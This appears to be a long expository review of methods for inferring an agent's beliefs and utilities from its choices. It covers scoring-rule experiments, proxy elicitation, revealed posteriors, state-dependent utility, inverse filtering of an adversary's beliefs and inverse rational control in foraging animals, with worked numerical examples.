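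Many people may report closer to 50% than they believe because the table of winning chances makes this look like worthwhile protection against being wrong. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Some students explained afterwards that they kept reporting 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Risk aversion, which the rule was supposed to neutralise, did not predict who misreported. When Danz and colleagues removed any mention of beliefs and asked people to choose a pair of winning chances from the list, most still failed to choose the best one.

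Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards the middle. Danz and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the quadratic rule. Explaining the payments raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

Errors in reported beliefs can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants were not told the details of how their estimates would be rewarded, men put their chance of coming first in a group of four 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well, and this confidence explained part of the difference in entry. When participants were told the details, the gap in confidence shrank to a statistically insignificant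 4 points. An observer with only the second set of data would have attributed to taste a difference in entry that was partly due to belief.

Hiding the payments gives better answers, but the students were then honest because they trusted the experimenter's assurance that honesty paid, not because of the payment rule itself. Only one of the 60 students who had to rely on that assurance asked to see the details afterwards. An agent with a strong reason to lie might want to check. Niederle and Vesterlund had originally used a cruder question, paying $1 to anyone who correctly guessed their own rank. That leaves little room for hedging, but the answer only shows which rank the person thought most likely, so the observer is again left with a range of beliefs consistent with it.

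None of this helps when the agent has an outside stake in the outcome. The political expert would still rather win $8 if the candidate loses than if the candidate wins, whatever rule decides who gets the money.

### Asking about something else

When an agent has a stake in an event, Tsakas proposes asking instead about a related event in which the agent has no stake. He calls this related event a proxy.

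His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may or may not recover within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal her belief. Now suppose he enters a trial of a new drug, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. Neither of them learns which he got. The observer asks her two questions:

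- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 80%.
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 40%.

A scoring rule can pay for these answers despite her stakes. The observer pays for the answer about recovery only if he recovers. Money may be worth a lot to her in that case, but it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo. Her stake therefore multiplies the value of every possible payment for that answer by the same number, so her best report doesn't change. The same is true of the other answer.

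Let *R* be the probability she gives to his recovering, now that he is in the trial. Her two answers have to average out to the known 50% chance of the drug:

0.80*R* + 0.40(1 − *R*) = 0.50.

The solution is *R* = 25%. Multiplying through gives her probability for each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% |
| Placebo | 5% | 45% |

The trial may have improved his chances of recovery, so 25% is not the probability she assigned before it. A placebo should not change his chances. She assigns 50% to his receiving the placebo and 5% to his receiving it and recovering, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 5/50, or 10%. This is the belief the observer wanted to infer.

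The observer can then work out her utility as well. Suppose she would pay at most 10,000 for a policy that pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would infer that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery. Since she actually gives him a 10% chance, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. Tsakas's figures are hypothetical, but they show how far off the usual assumption can be.

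The method relies on four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had.
- Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the stated 50% chance of the drug.
- She thinks the treatment and the recovery are related.

Her answers can show only whether the last condition holds, because they would be equal if she thought the drug useless. The observer has to use common sense to justify the others. A drug with unpleasant side effects would violate the first, and a husband who feels better because he knows he is in a trial would violate the second. Tsakas compares choosing a proxy to choosing an instrumental variable in statistics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. If the trial is unsuitable, the observer might use a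 gene that half of men carry and that affects only recovery. With more than two states, the proxy needs at least as many possible results as there are states.

The observer can also make a proxy. In the political expert's case, the observer could ask several forecasters who will win, then put a green ball in an urn for each forecaster who names the candidate and a red ball for each who doesn't. The observer then adds blank balls, half green and half red, that represent no forecast, and draws a ball. Suppose the ball is green, and the observer tells the expert that half of the green balls are real forecasts. How likely is this ball to be a real forecast if the candidate wins, and if he loses?

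An expert with a 50% belief who thinks the forecasters are right three times out of four should answer 60% and 33%. The averaging equation then gives a 62.5% chance of a win, given the green ball. The ball is a blank in 40% of those wins, so the chance of both a win and a blank is 25%. Dividing this by the 50% chance of a blank recovers her belief of 50%. The observer doesn't need to know how accurate she thinks the forecasters are. But the expert must not be able to work out the number of blanks, since that would tell her how many forecasters had named the candidate.

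When the proxy is only loosely related to the state, a small error in the expert's answers can cause a large error in the inferred belief. Suppose she thinks the forecasters are right just 52% of the time. Her honest answers would then be about 51% and 49%. If she says 48% instead of 49%, the inferred belief rises from about 50% to 65%. Errors matter much less with a strong proxy. In the version with good forecasters, shading the answers towards the middle, to 57% and 38%, moves the result only to 54%.

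People also find it hard to reason separately about "if he wins" and "if he loses", and any scoring rule used for the answers has its own problems. Tsakas acknowledges these difficulties but sets them aside. He proves that the method works for an agent that reasons correctly, which is not yet evidence that it works on people.

### Comparing choices with the truth

An observer may not need to ask the agent anything if the agent makes the same kind of decision many times and the observer learns the right answer each time. According to Tsakas, Jay Lu's related 2019 method could use such records of hiring decisions, loan approvals and medical advice. A one-off event, such as a particular presidential election, doesn't provide them.

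The trouble with an ordinary record of choices, as Caplin (2016) explains in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, is that it mixes up what people want with what they perceive. Adding the true state to the record helps to separate them. Suppose a screen shows a cloud of dots, and an agent has to say whether more of them are on the left or on the right. Each is equally likely. The agent picks left in 80% of the left states and in 40% of the right states. In 100 rounds that comes to:

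| | Picks left | Picks right |
|---|---|---|
| More dots on the left | 40 | 10 |
| More dots on the right | 20 | 30 |

When the agent picks left, left is correct in 40 of 60 rounds, or 2/3. When it picks right, left is correct in 10 of 40 rounds, or 1/4. These are the agent's revealed posteriors, meaning the beliefs it holds at the moment of choice if it understands its own situation. In general, the observer calculates a revealed posterior by dividing the probability of an action and a state occurring together by the overall probability of the action, as Caplin (2022) sets out in *Revealed Bayesian Learning*.

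The observer can now look for a utility that makes both choices optimal. Let *L* be how much better a correct answer is than a wrong one when the dots are on the left, and let *R* be the same for the right. If the agent's probability for left is 2/3, picking left is optimal when (2/3)*L* is at least (1/3)*R*, so *R* can't be more than twice *L*. If its probability for left is 1/4, picking right is optimal when (3/4)*R* is at least (1/4)*L*, so *R* must be at least a third of *L*. Any ratio of *R* to *L* between 1/3 and 2 therefore explains both choices.

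The observer can compare the agent's utilities across states here because they have assumed that the agent's beliefs match the real frequencies. They cannot make this comparison from bets alone.

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, give the general test. The one observable sign that an agent updates correctly and maximises expected utility is that it could not do better by taking some other action every time it chose a given one. For the agent with the dots, this means that changing all its "left" answers to "right", or the reverse, must not raise its average utility. Given the agent's record, the test is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown utilities, so it is another linear programme.

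If the odds change, the same choices may no longer fit any preference between the prizes. Suppose a good prize and a bad prize lie behind two doors, and the good one is behind the left door 80% of the time. The agent again picks left in 80% of the rounds when the good prize is there and in 40% of the rounds when it isn't. When the agent picks the right-hand door, the good prize is actually behind the left one 57% of the time. Neither preference explains these choices, because an agent that wanted the good prize would do better by always picking left, and one that wanted the bad prize would do better by never picking left. Caplin and Martin (2011), in a draft of the same paper, show that at these odds an agent that wants the good prize must pick left, when the prize is there, at a rate of at least 75% plus a quarter of the rate at which it picks left when the prize isn't there.

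The draft also has a case where trouble noticing things looks like a change of taste. The good prize is again equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gets it 90% of the time when it is on the left, but only 30% of the time when it is on the right. Somebody who saw only the rounds with the good prize on the right would conclude that the agent prefers the bad one. But when the agent picks left, the good prize is there 56% of the time, and when it picks right, the good prize is there 75% of the time. The agent always chooses the likelier door given what it has noticed, but it has trouble noticing things on the right.

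The method assumes that the agent knows the true odds and how reliable its impressions are. Caplin and Martin justify this by arguing that in a familiar setting, the agent has learned from experience what tends to happen when it acts on a given impression. An experimenter can also announce the odds. Outside the laboratory, the assumption is often doubtful. If the agent with the dots wrongly believed that left was correct 80% of the time, its beliefs when answering would be 89% and 57%, not the 67% and 25% that the observer calculated. The observer would have mistaken the accuracy of the agent's choices for its beliefs. The method therefore cannot detect overconfidence, which is one of the main reasons to measure beliefs.

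The revealed posterior is also only an average. An agent whose revealed posterior when picking left is 2/3 might have been 90% sure in a third of those rounds and 55% sure in the rest. Caplin and Dean prove in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* that the agent must have had at least as much information as the revealed posteriors imply. It may also have had information that it didn't need for its choices.

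### Choosing what to notice

Counting dots takes effort, and an agent may decide that a small reward isn't worth it. In theories of rational inattention, the agent weighs better information against the effort of getting it. The observer can't see that effort, but can still test these theories.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 in some rounds and 10 in others. The agent is right with probability *a* when the reward is 5 and *b* when it is 10, and the attention it pays costs it *C* and *D* respectively. If it chose its attention well, copying the other rounds' attention can't help:

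- 5*a* − *C* ≥ 5*b* − *D*
- 10*b* − *D* ≥ 10*a* − *C*

Adding these inequalities cancels the costs and leaves 5(*b* − *a*) ≥ 0, so the agent's accuracy must not fall when the reward rises. If it does, no cost of attention can explain the record. Caplin and Dean (2014) collected this kind of data in experiments and found that in simple cases people adjust their attention to the reward as the theory requires.

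Some models assume instead that an agent has a fixed capacity to take in information and chooses only how to use it. Such an agent has no reason to save effort on low-reward rounds, so in this example its accuracy must be the same at both rewards. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) derives the general test for these models. Krishnamurthy applies the approach to sensors, testing whether a device's decisions are consistent with those of an agent that also optimises what it observes.

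Paying people to reveal their beliefs can change those beliefs. If a larger payment makes someone examine the evidence more closely, the observer measures a belief that the person wouldn't otherwise have held.

### Choices between imagined prospects

Another way to learn what money is worth to an agent in each state is to ask what it would choose if it held specified beliefs. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) describes a football fan deciding whether to watch a game at the stadium or on television. Before any forecast arrives, she can say what she would do if it gave a 15% chance of rain. Her answer depends on how much she hates sitting in the rain, not on how likely she currently thinks rain is.

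For example, the observer could ask the political expert to imagine a perfectly reliable forecast that gives the candidate a 50% chance, and then to choose between 100 if he wins and 50 if he loses. If she has no preference, money is worth half as much to her if he wins as if he loses. Her real bets implied odds of 1 to 2 on a win. Dividing those odds by one half gives 1 to 1, so she believes he has a 50% chance of winning.

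A consistency axiom connects the imagined choices to the real ones. If two options differ only in what happens in one state, the agent has to rank them the same way in both settings. With this axiom and the usual conditions for expected utility, Karni and Schmeidler prove that the agent's probabilities are unique, as long as in every state it cares which prize it gets. The last condition rules out the devastated Mr Smith, to whom no sum of money would matter if his wife died.

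Karni and Schmeidler's theory requires the agent to answer questions about forecasts and also to compare prospects in which the chance of rain differs, such as watching the match in a wet stadium and watching it at home while the sun shines. They admit that it is hard to think of a situation where anyone would face that choice, but they find the comparison conceivable.

Even the easier questions have two practical problems. Nobody can pay the expert according to an imaginary forecast, and she has to put her own opinion aside to answer. Suppose another expert has the same tastes but thinks the candidate has a 70% chance of winning. When she is told to imagine a 50% chance, her own opinion still influences her, and she answers as if the chance were 60%. She is then indifferent between receiving 100 if he wins and 75 if he loses, so the observer concludes that money is worth three quarters as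 much to her if he wins as if he loses. Combined with her real bets, this gives an inferred belief of 61%, although her actual belief is 70%.

### Actions that change the odds

Karni and Schmeidler noticed that people sometimes choose between different probabilities of the same event. For example, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes their chance of surviving the trip. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008) builds a method on such choices, so it doesn't need imaginary forecasts.

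In one of his examples, an agent gets the result of a cholesterol test, then decides whether to diet and exercise and what insurance to buy. Suppose exercising reduces its utility by 1 unit. After a bad result, exercise cuts the chance of a heart attack from 20% to 10%. After a good result, it cuts the chance from 4% to 3%. Let *G* be the utility the agent gains from avoiding a heart attack, taking into account any insurance payout. The net benefit of exercise is 0.10*G* − 1 after a bad result and 0.01*G* − 1 after a good one.

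If a policy is so generous that the agent would be equally well off either way, then *G* is zero and exercise just makes the agent 1 unit worse off, whatever the test result. The observer can recognise this policy without knowing any probabilities or utilities, because it is the one under which the test result doesn't change how strongly the agent prefers the sofa.

Karni calls this a constant utility bet. It serves the purpose Savage intended for constant acts, but the observer identifies it from behaviour instead of assuming that a fixed sum is worth the same in every state. Two such bets show how much money is worth in one state relative to another. Suppose one such policy pays nothing to a healthy agent and 300 after a heart attack, and another pays 10 and 305. Switching from the first to the second raises the agent's utility by the same amount in both states, so an extra 10 when healthy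 is worth as much as an extra 5 after a heart attack. The observer can then correct the agent's betting odds for this difference, as in the case of the expert.

The method assumes that the test result changes the agent's beliefs but not its tastes, so exercise must be equally tiresome after good news and bad. An agent that enjoys running when it feels healthy would mislead the observer. A suitable policy may also not exist. If the heart attack would be fatal, no payment to the agent's family might make up for it.

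The agent must also be able to influence the outcome, because Karni's proof of uniqueness fails if the agent's actions don't change any of the probabilities. The method therefore suits accident insurance and health, but it can't be used to infer what an expert believes about a foreign election, or what anyone believes about a fact that is already settled.

Where the agent does have some influence, being wrong about its belief can lead to bad decisions. In the previous section, the client who was wrong about the expert's belief still predicted her bets correctly after a new poll. Karni points to work on insurance where a similar mistake does matter. An insurer who assigns the wrong belief and utility to a customer may respond to new information by rewriting the policy into one that the customer accepts but that no longer encourages the precautions the insurer wanted.

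### When having several beliefs helps

The rescaling argument applies to an agent with one definite belief. Mononen shows that it often fails for an agent with a range of beliefs, such as one that judges each option by the belief under which it does worst. An observer can mistake this caution for pessimism, but can also use it to infer the agent's beliefs.

Suppose an agent thinks the chance of injury is somewhere between 10% and 40%. The observer tries to explain its behaviour with a different utility function, which halves the value of money after an injury. To compensate, each probability of injury has to double. The 10% belief becomes weights of 0.2 on injury and 0.9 on health, which total 1.1. The 40% belief becomes 0.8 and 0.6, which total 1.4. If the agent had a single belief, the observer could divide the weights by their total to get probabilities again. But dividing by two different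 totals changes which belief is the worst and how bad it is, so the new explanation no longer leads to the same choices.

The evidence would be a sudden drop in the agent's demand for insurance. As long as the agent would be worse off injured than healthy, its worst case is a 40% chance of injury. Once it has so much cover that it would be better off injured, its worst case is a 10% chance. Suppose money is worth twice as much to it after an injury. Before its worst case changes, it will give up as much as 1.33 units of money when healthy for 1 more when injured (0.4 × 2 / 0.6), but afterwards it will give up only 0.22 (0.1 × 2 / 0.9).

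The drop comes where the agent is equally well off in both states, so the observer can use it in the same way as Karni's constant utility bets. Suppose that when the agent has 100 if healthy, the drop comes at 140 if injured, and that when it has 110 if healthy, the drop comes at 145 if injured. Then an extra 10 when healthy is worth as much to the agent as an extra 5 when injured, so money is worth twice as much to it after an injury. Correcting the two rates of exchange by this factor recovers the beliefs of 40% and 10%.

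Mononen proves that this works for a wide class of models of choice under uncertainty, provided the agent's uncertainty is "full-dimensional". With two states, the agent must have more than one belief. With more states, it must have some doubt about the relative likelihood of every pair. If an agent is unsure how likely an injury is but certain that a broken leg is twice as likely as a broken arm, an observer still can't separate that belief from how much the agent minds each injury. Mononen calls the impossibility under ordinary expected utility a knife-edge case, because the slightest doubt of the right kind removes it.

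That is mathematically correct, but a slight doubt leaves little evidence. If the agent's range ran from 24% to 26%, its willingness to pay for more cover would fall by about 10% at the switch, compared with 83% in the example. An observer would need very precise data to find the switch.

The observer also has to know what kind of caution the agent has. In some of the models that Mononen covers, the agent penalises each belief according to how implausible it seems. The observer can then no longer tell from the amount of insurance the agent buys where it is equally well off in every state, because the penalties shift that point. The observer can still recover the beliefs by comparing purchases at two levels of wealth to learn how much an extra sum is worth in each state. But people's demand for insurance may drop suddenly for other reasons, such as only wanting to cover a particular bill.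 An observer who mistook such a drop for the point of equal utility would get a precise but wrong answer.

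## Following beliefs that change as the agent learns

Fitting one belief to several choices makes sense only if the agent's belief stays the same between them. To track the beliefs of an agent that keeps learning, the observer needs to model both how it learns and how it chooses.

### From the rain to the awning

A café manager works in a windowless office and controls the awning over the terrace. Every ten minutes, a sensor on the roof reports rain or no rain. Each report is right 80% of the time, whatever the earlier reports were. The manager starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that it is raining, and has the awning out only when she is more than 90% sure it is raining. A waiter on the terrace can see the weather and the awning, but not the reports.

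The manager is the agent and the waiter is the observer. The manager receives a report that depends on the weather, uses it to update her belief, and acts on that belief. The waiter sees only the weather and her action, and has to infer the report and the updated belief.

Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues (2019), in *What Did Your Adversary Believe?*, study the same chain with an adversary in the manager's place. The adversary's automated system measures the observer's state, such as its position, with a noisy sensor, then updates its belief and acts. The observer knows its own state and wants to infer the adversary's belief about it, so that it can predict the adversary's next action.

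Suppose it keeps raining on the terrace. After one report, the manager thinks rain is 80% likely if the sensor reported rain and 20% likely if it didn't. She leaves the awning in either way, so the waiter can't tell from the awning which she believes. But he knows that it is raining and that the sensor is right 80% of the time, so he thinks there is an 80% chance that she puts rain at 80% and a 20% chance that she puts it at 20%.

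After the second report, there are three possibilities:

| Reports | Her belief in rain | Chance of these reports in the rain | Awning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain both times | 94% | 64% | Out |
| One of each | 50% | 32% | In |
| No rain both times | 6% | 4% | In |

If the awning is still in, the waiter can rule out the first row. The other two rows had a combined probability of 36%, so he now assigns a probability of 32/36, or 8/9, to a belief of 50% and 4/36, or 1/9, to a belief of about 6%.

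From the awning alone, the waiter could have concluded only that her belief was 90% or less, which is the consistent set for that action. With a model of how she learns, the waiter can narrow this to two values and work out how likely each one is.

The waiter's conclusions about what the manager thinks also depend on the weather, even when she does the same thing. On a dry day, two false reports of rain have only a 4% chance and two correct reports have a 64% chance. If the awning is in after two reports, the waiter should give a probability of 1/3 to her having a belief of 50% and 2/3 to her having a belief of 6%.

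### The inverse filter

Engineers call a rule for updating a belief from a stream of signals a filter. The waiter's calculation is an inverse filter, because he is estimating the output of somebody else's filter. He keeps a list of beliefs that the manager might hold, with a weight for each, and updates the weights after every action. The new weight of a belief *b* is proportional to

(chance of the observed action under *b*) × (sum, over each old belief *a*, of the weight of *a* × the chance of the signal that turns *a* into *b*).

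The chance of the signal is its chance given the true state, which the observer knows. If no signal turns *a* into *b*, that term is zero. Dividing by the total makes the new weights add up to 1.

The sum has two terms for a belief of 50% after the second report, because the manager could have been at 80% and then received a report of no rain, or at 20% and then received a report of rain. The sum is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, as in the table.

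The first factor can allow for mistakes, so that one slip doesn't rule out the manager's true belief. Suppose she forgets to put the awning out 5% of the time when she means to. If the awning is in, the 94% belief then keeps a weight of 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032, about 8% of the new total.

An observer who wants a single number can take the weighted average of the possible beliefs, which is about 45% here. Mattila and colleagues use this average as their estimate because it has the smallest expected squared error. However, it may be a belief the agent could not hold. In this example, the manager's belief is either 50% or 6%, and no pair of reports could have brought it to 45%.

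### What later actions reveal

The waiter can also revise his view of what the manager believed earlier. Suppose it keeps raining, and the awning stays in after the third report but comes out after the fourth. The manager must have been at 50% after the second report, because if she had been at 6%, two more reports of rain would only have brought her back to 50%.

Suppose the awning is still in after the fourth report. If she had been at 50%, there was a 36% chance of this, because she would have put it out after two more reports of rain. If she had been at 6%, it was certain. The waiter multiplies his earlier weights of 8/9 and 1/9 by 0.36 and 1, then divides by the total. He now thinks there is a 74% chance that she had been at 50% and a 26% chance that she had been at 6%.

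Using later evidence in this way is called smoothing. The smoothed weight of a belief is proportional to its weight in the inverse filter times the probability that an agent starting from that belief would take all the later actions.

The observer works out the second factor backwards. At the end of the record it is 1, because there are no later actions to explain. One step earlier, the observer considers each signal that could arrive next and the belief it would produce. For each signal, they multiply its chance by the chance of the next action under the new belief, and by the factor they have already worked out for that belief. Adding up these products gives the factor for the earlier belief. (The formula printed in the paper takes the signal's chance from the earlier state. In the paper's own model, a signal depends on the state at the time it arrives.)

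Mattila and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated adversary with three possible states, three possible signals and two actions. The adversary took the first action when it gave the first state a probability of at least 50%, and the second action otherwise. In one example, later actions ruled out a belief that the inverse filter had left possible at the third step. Over 1,000 six-step runs, the smoother was more accurate on average until the last step, where the two methods are the same because there are no later actions.

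This confirms that the smoother works when the observer's model is right. In the simulation, the observer knew how the state changes, how reliable the adversary's sensor was, what rule the adversary acted on and what the adversary believed at the start. Mattila and colleagues argue that the observer controls its own movements and can work out what a rational adversary would do in each situation. They admit that knowing the sensor's reliability is a stronger assumption. In earlier work, they estimated it by finding the value that makes the observed actions most probable. The waiter could do this by counting. If the awning is out after the second report on 64% of rainy days, the sensor must be right about 80% of the time, because 0.8² = 0.64.

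### Too many possible beliefs

The café example was easy because the weather stayed the same, so the order of the reports didn't matter. After *k* reports, the manager could therefore hold one of only *k* + 1 beliefs.

Suppose instead that she allows a 10% chance of the weather changing between reports. A belief of 80% fades to 74% before the next report arrives (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If that report is "no rain", her belief drops to 42%. The same two reports in the opposite order leave her at 58%, because she gives the more recent one more weight. The number of possible beliefs after two reports rises from three to four.

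If each signal can take *Y* values, the list can grow to *Y*ᵏ beliefs after *k* steps. With three possible values, that is 729 beliefs after six steps and about 3.5 billion after twenty. Mattila and colleagues suggest particle methods, which follow a random sample of the candidates. The observer could also round the beliefs, which keeps the list at a fixed length. Rounding may be realistic, since few agents can tell a belief of 70% from one of 71%.

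### Agents who choose their own evidence

Unlike the manager, who waits for reports, a doctor decides which tests to order and when to stop. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) infer an agent's priorities from such decisions. Their agent weighs the harm of a wrong decision, the harm of running out of time and the cost of each test, which can all vary with the disease or the test. For example, if a doctor keeps testing for a lethal disease long after she would have stopped for a mild one, the extra testing shows how much worse she considers it to miss the lethal disease.

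In this model, the agent also learns from the passage of time. Suppose a doctor believes a patient has one of two diseases, each with 50% probability. The first causes a complication on 30% of days and the second on 10%. After a day without a complication, the doctor's probability for the first disease falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 44%, before any test result comes back. An observer who counted only the tests would therefore get the doctor's belief wrong.

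Jarrett and van der Schaar use the updated belief as a compact description of what a doctor does. They don't claim that doctors do this arithmetic, and they expect that real decision-makers don't perform exact Bayesian inference. An observer can use this description to compare doctors' priorities, but it is weaker evidence about what any of them thinks.

### When the agent has the wrong model

Suppose the manager mistakenly thinks her sensor is right 95% of the time. A single report of rain then raises her belief that it will rain from 50% to 95%, so she puts the awning out after the first report instead of waiting for a second. On rainy days the waiter can see how reliable the sensor really is from how often the awning comes out, and he can try to infer how reliable she thinks it is from how soon it comes out.

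But a manager who knows that the sensor is right 80% of the time, and needs to be only 75% sure of rain, would behave the same way. Both have the awning out whenever reports of rain outnumber reports of no rain. More days like these won't help the waiter tell whether the manager is overconfident or dislikes wet tables more.

A forecast that both managers trust would help. If the forecast chance of rain were 10% beforehand, two reports of rain would raise the first manager's estimate to 98%, enough to put out the awning. The second manager's estimate would rise to only 64%, so that manager would need a third report.

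Most agents also have to think about what their actions will lead to. Economists and engineers describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and signals, how the actions change the state, how likely each signal is in each state, and what rewards the agent gets. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one and on the action. The agent can't see the state, but its belief sums up everything useful in the signals it has had. It can therefore plan as if the belief were the state, using the rule

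value of an action = expected reward now + discount × average value of the best action from the next belief,

where the average is over the signals the agent might get.

An observer who ignores planning can badly misjudge an animal's beliefs. Suppose an animal feeds from a box. When the box is empty, food worth 1 appears with a 10% chance at each step and stays until the animal takes it. Opening the box takes effort worth 0.3. An animal that thinks one step ahead opens it after four steps, when the chance of food first passes 30%. But whether or not it finds food, the box is then empty and the wait starts again. An animal that maximises its average gain per step therefore waits for ten steps, when the chance of food is 65%.

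The same waiting time can also come from different combinations of belief and cost:

| Chance per step that food appears, as the animal believes | Cost of opening | Waiting time | Its belief in food when it opens the box | Waiting time if the food is worth 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 5 steps | 67% | 17 steps |
| 10% | 0.1 | 5 steps | 41% | 10 steps |

An observer who sees either animal open the box every five steps can't tell whether it expects food to come back quickly or just doesn't mind opening boxes. Making the food less valuable distinguishes the two animals, as the last column shows.

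### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face this problem when a trained animal does worse than it could. The animal may be making random errors. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, explore the possibility that it is instead acting optimally for a world slightly different from the real one. They call such an agent rational, even though its behaviour isn't optimal in the actual task.

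The observer starts by assuming that the agent knows the structure of the task but may be wrong about the numbers in it. For an animal at a feeding box, these numbers include how often food appears and how reliable any cues are. The observer adds the animal's private costs and rewards to the list, and then searches for the numbers that best explain its behaviour:

1. Guess a value for every number on the list.
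2. Solve the POMDP for those values, to find how good each action is from each belief. The logit rule turns this into a probability for each action, so that the agent sometimes makes small mistakes.
3. Use the signals and the actions to work out which beliefs such an agent would probably have held at each moment.
4. Change the values to make the actions more probable given those beliefs, and return to step 2.

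The search ends when no small change improves the fit. The observer then has an estimate of the agent's model of the world, its costs, and its belief at every moment. This method of alternating between estimating hidden quantities and improving the model is called expectation–maximisation. It never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

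Wu and colleagues tried this on a simulated animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a colour on the box gives an unreliable clue about whether it contains food. The animal can open a box, walk, or rest in the middle. It gains 1 for food, loses 0.3 for opening a box, and loses 0.4 for walking from one box to the other.

The experimenters gave the animal false beliefs about the boxes. In the first box, food appeared with a 15% chance per step and disappeared with a 5% chance, but the animal believed the chances were 20% and 10%. Three steps after emptying this box, if it ignored the colour, it would have put the chance of food at 44% when it was really 37%.

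The method approximately recovered the false beliefs and the costs from 5,000 steps of behaviour. The estimated belief at each moment correlated strongly with the true one. Another simulated animal, built from the estimates, divided its time between the places in nearly the same way as the original and waited about as long between openings.

The remaining errors were systematic. In the estimates, food appeared more often and disappeared less often than the simulated animal believed, and opening a box cost more. The optimistic beliefs would make an animal open boxes more often, but the higher cost would counteract this. This is the trade-off from the table above, and it makes the close match in behaviour weak evidence for the estimates. Comparing them with the animal's known beliefs gives much better evidence, but this is possible only in a simulation.

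### Catching fireflies

In the two-box study, the observer could see the colours that the animal saw, but usually an observer can't see what reaches an animal's senses. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extend the method to this case, and to movements of any speed or direction.

The task comes from experiments in virtual reality. A target called a firefly blinks somewhere on a plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to judge its position from how the ground seems to move past. If it underestimates its speed by a fifth, it will head for a firefly 10 metres away but stop after 12.5 metres.

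Solving the problem again for every guess about the agent's model would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues train one neural network on many versions of the task, with the numbers that define each version as an extra input. The network then gives a good action for any belief and any guess about the model. Because they can't observe what the agent perceived, they draw 50 possible histories of its perceptions. They then look for the values of those numbers that make both the imagined perceptions and the real actions as probable as possible.

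When Kwon and colleagues tested their method on the movements of simulated agents pursuing 500 fireflies, the estimates closely matched the true values. They had no other method to compare theirs with, because none existed for continuous movement.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, explain why the method can work. Inferring an agent's rewards and its model of the world together is generally an ill-posed problem because it has too many answers. Restricting the search to a narrow family of models can make it solvable. The simulated agents in all three papers belonged to the family that the observer searched, but a real monkey may not. Daptardar and colleagues warn that finding the best fit within the family doesn't show that an animal's behaviour belongs to it, and the observer may have to widen the family.

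The method also assumes that the agent's wrong model never changes. In the table above, the first animal expects to find food 67% of the times it opens the box. If food actually appears at a 10% rate, the animal will find it only 41% of the time. A real animal might revise its expectation after finding the box empty a few hundred times.

Brain activity could provide a separate check on beliefs inferred from behaviour. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) proposes using behaviour and neural activity together. Pitkow describes a test on an artificial neural network trained to forage, in which the team inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found matching patterns in its activity. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts*, Pitkow would be more confident in an animal's inferred thoughts if they changed in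 parallel with its brain activity.

A parallel between a brain signal and the inferred belief would be good evidence that the animal tracks something like the chance of food, but weaker evidence about its exact belief. Both animals in the table become steadily more confident over the same five steps, so a signal that rose over those steps would run parallel to either animal's belief.

Animal studies are starting to include the independent changes in conditions that an observer needs to separate beliefs from costs. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, researchers varied the timing of food and the reliability of cues independently while three macaques foraged. The animals responded to how often food came and also to the combination of time, uncertainty and the cost of acting.

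### Mistakes about what actions do

Someone who skids on an icy road may know where the car is and where it should go, and be wrong only about what the brakes will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer this kind of mistake by watching people do tasks whose goals are known. They look for the laws of motion under which those people's actions would have been nearly optimal, using the logit rule to allow for some randomness.

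Watching an agent do a single task isn't enough to identify its beliefs because, as Reddy and colleagues point out, the agent might always expect every action to lead to the best possible result. For example, an agent that keeps pressing the left button to reach the right-hand end of a corridor may think that the buttons are swapped, or that the left button always takes it to its goal. If it then presses the right button to reach the left-hand end, only the first explanation fits both tasks.

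In a simulated grid of 49 squares, an agent had scrambled beliefs about what its four buttons did. The method's estimates of those beliefs became more accurate as the agent pursued more targets, and were much better when the scrambling was the same in every square than when it varied between squares. In another test, a simulated agent kept overshooting because it ignored inertia and thought that pressing a key set its speed, when the key changed its current speed. The method recovered both mistakes from the agent's failures.

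Knowing an agent's mistakes helps an observer infer its goals in new tasks. When Reddy and colleagues assumed that the agent with the scrambled buttons understood the buttons, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to find the agent's goals. It succeeded once they had estimated the agent's beliefs from the tasks with known goals. Learning the goals and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this, because it shows that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its errors.

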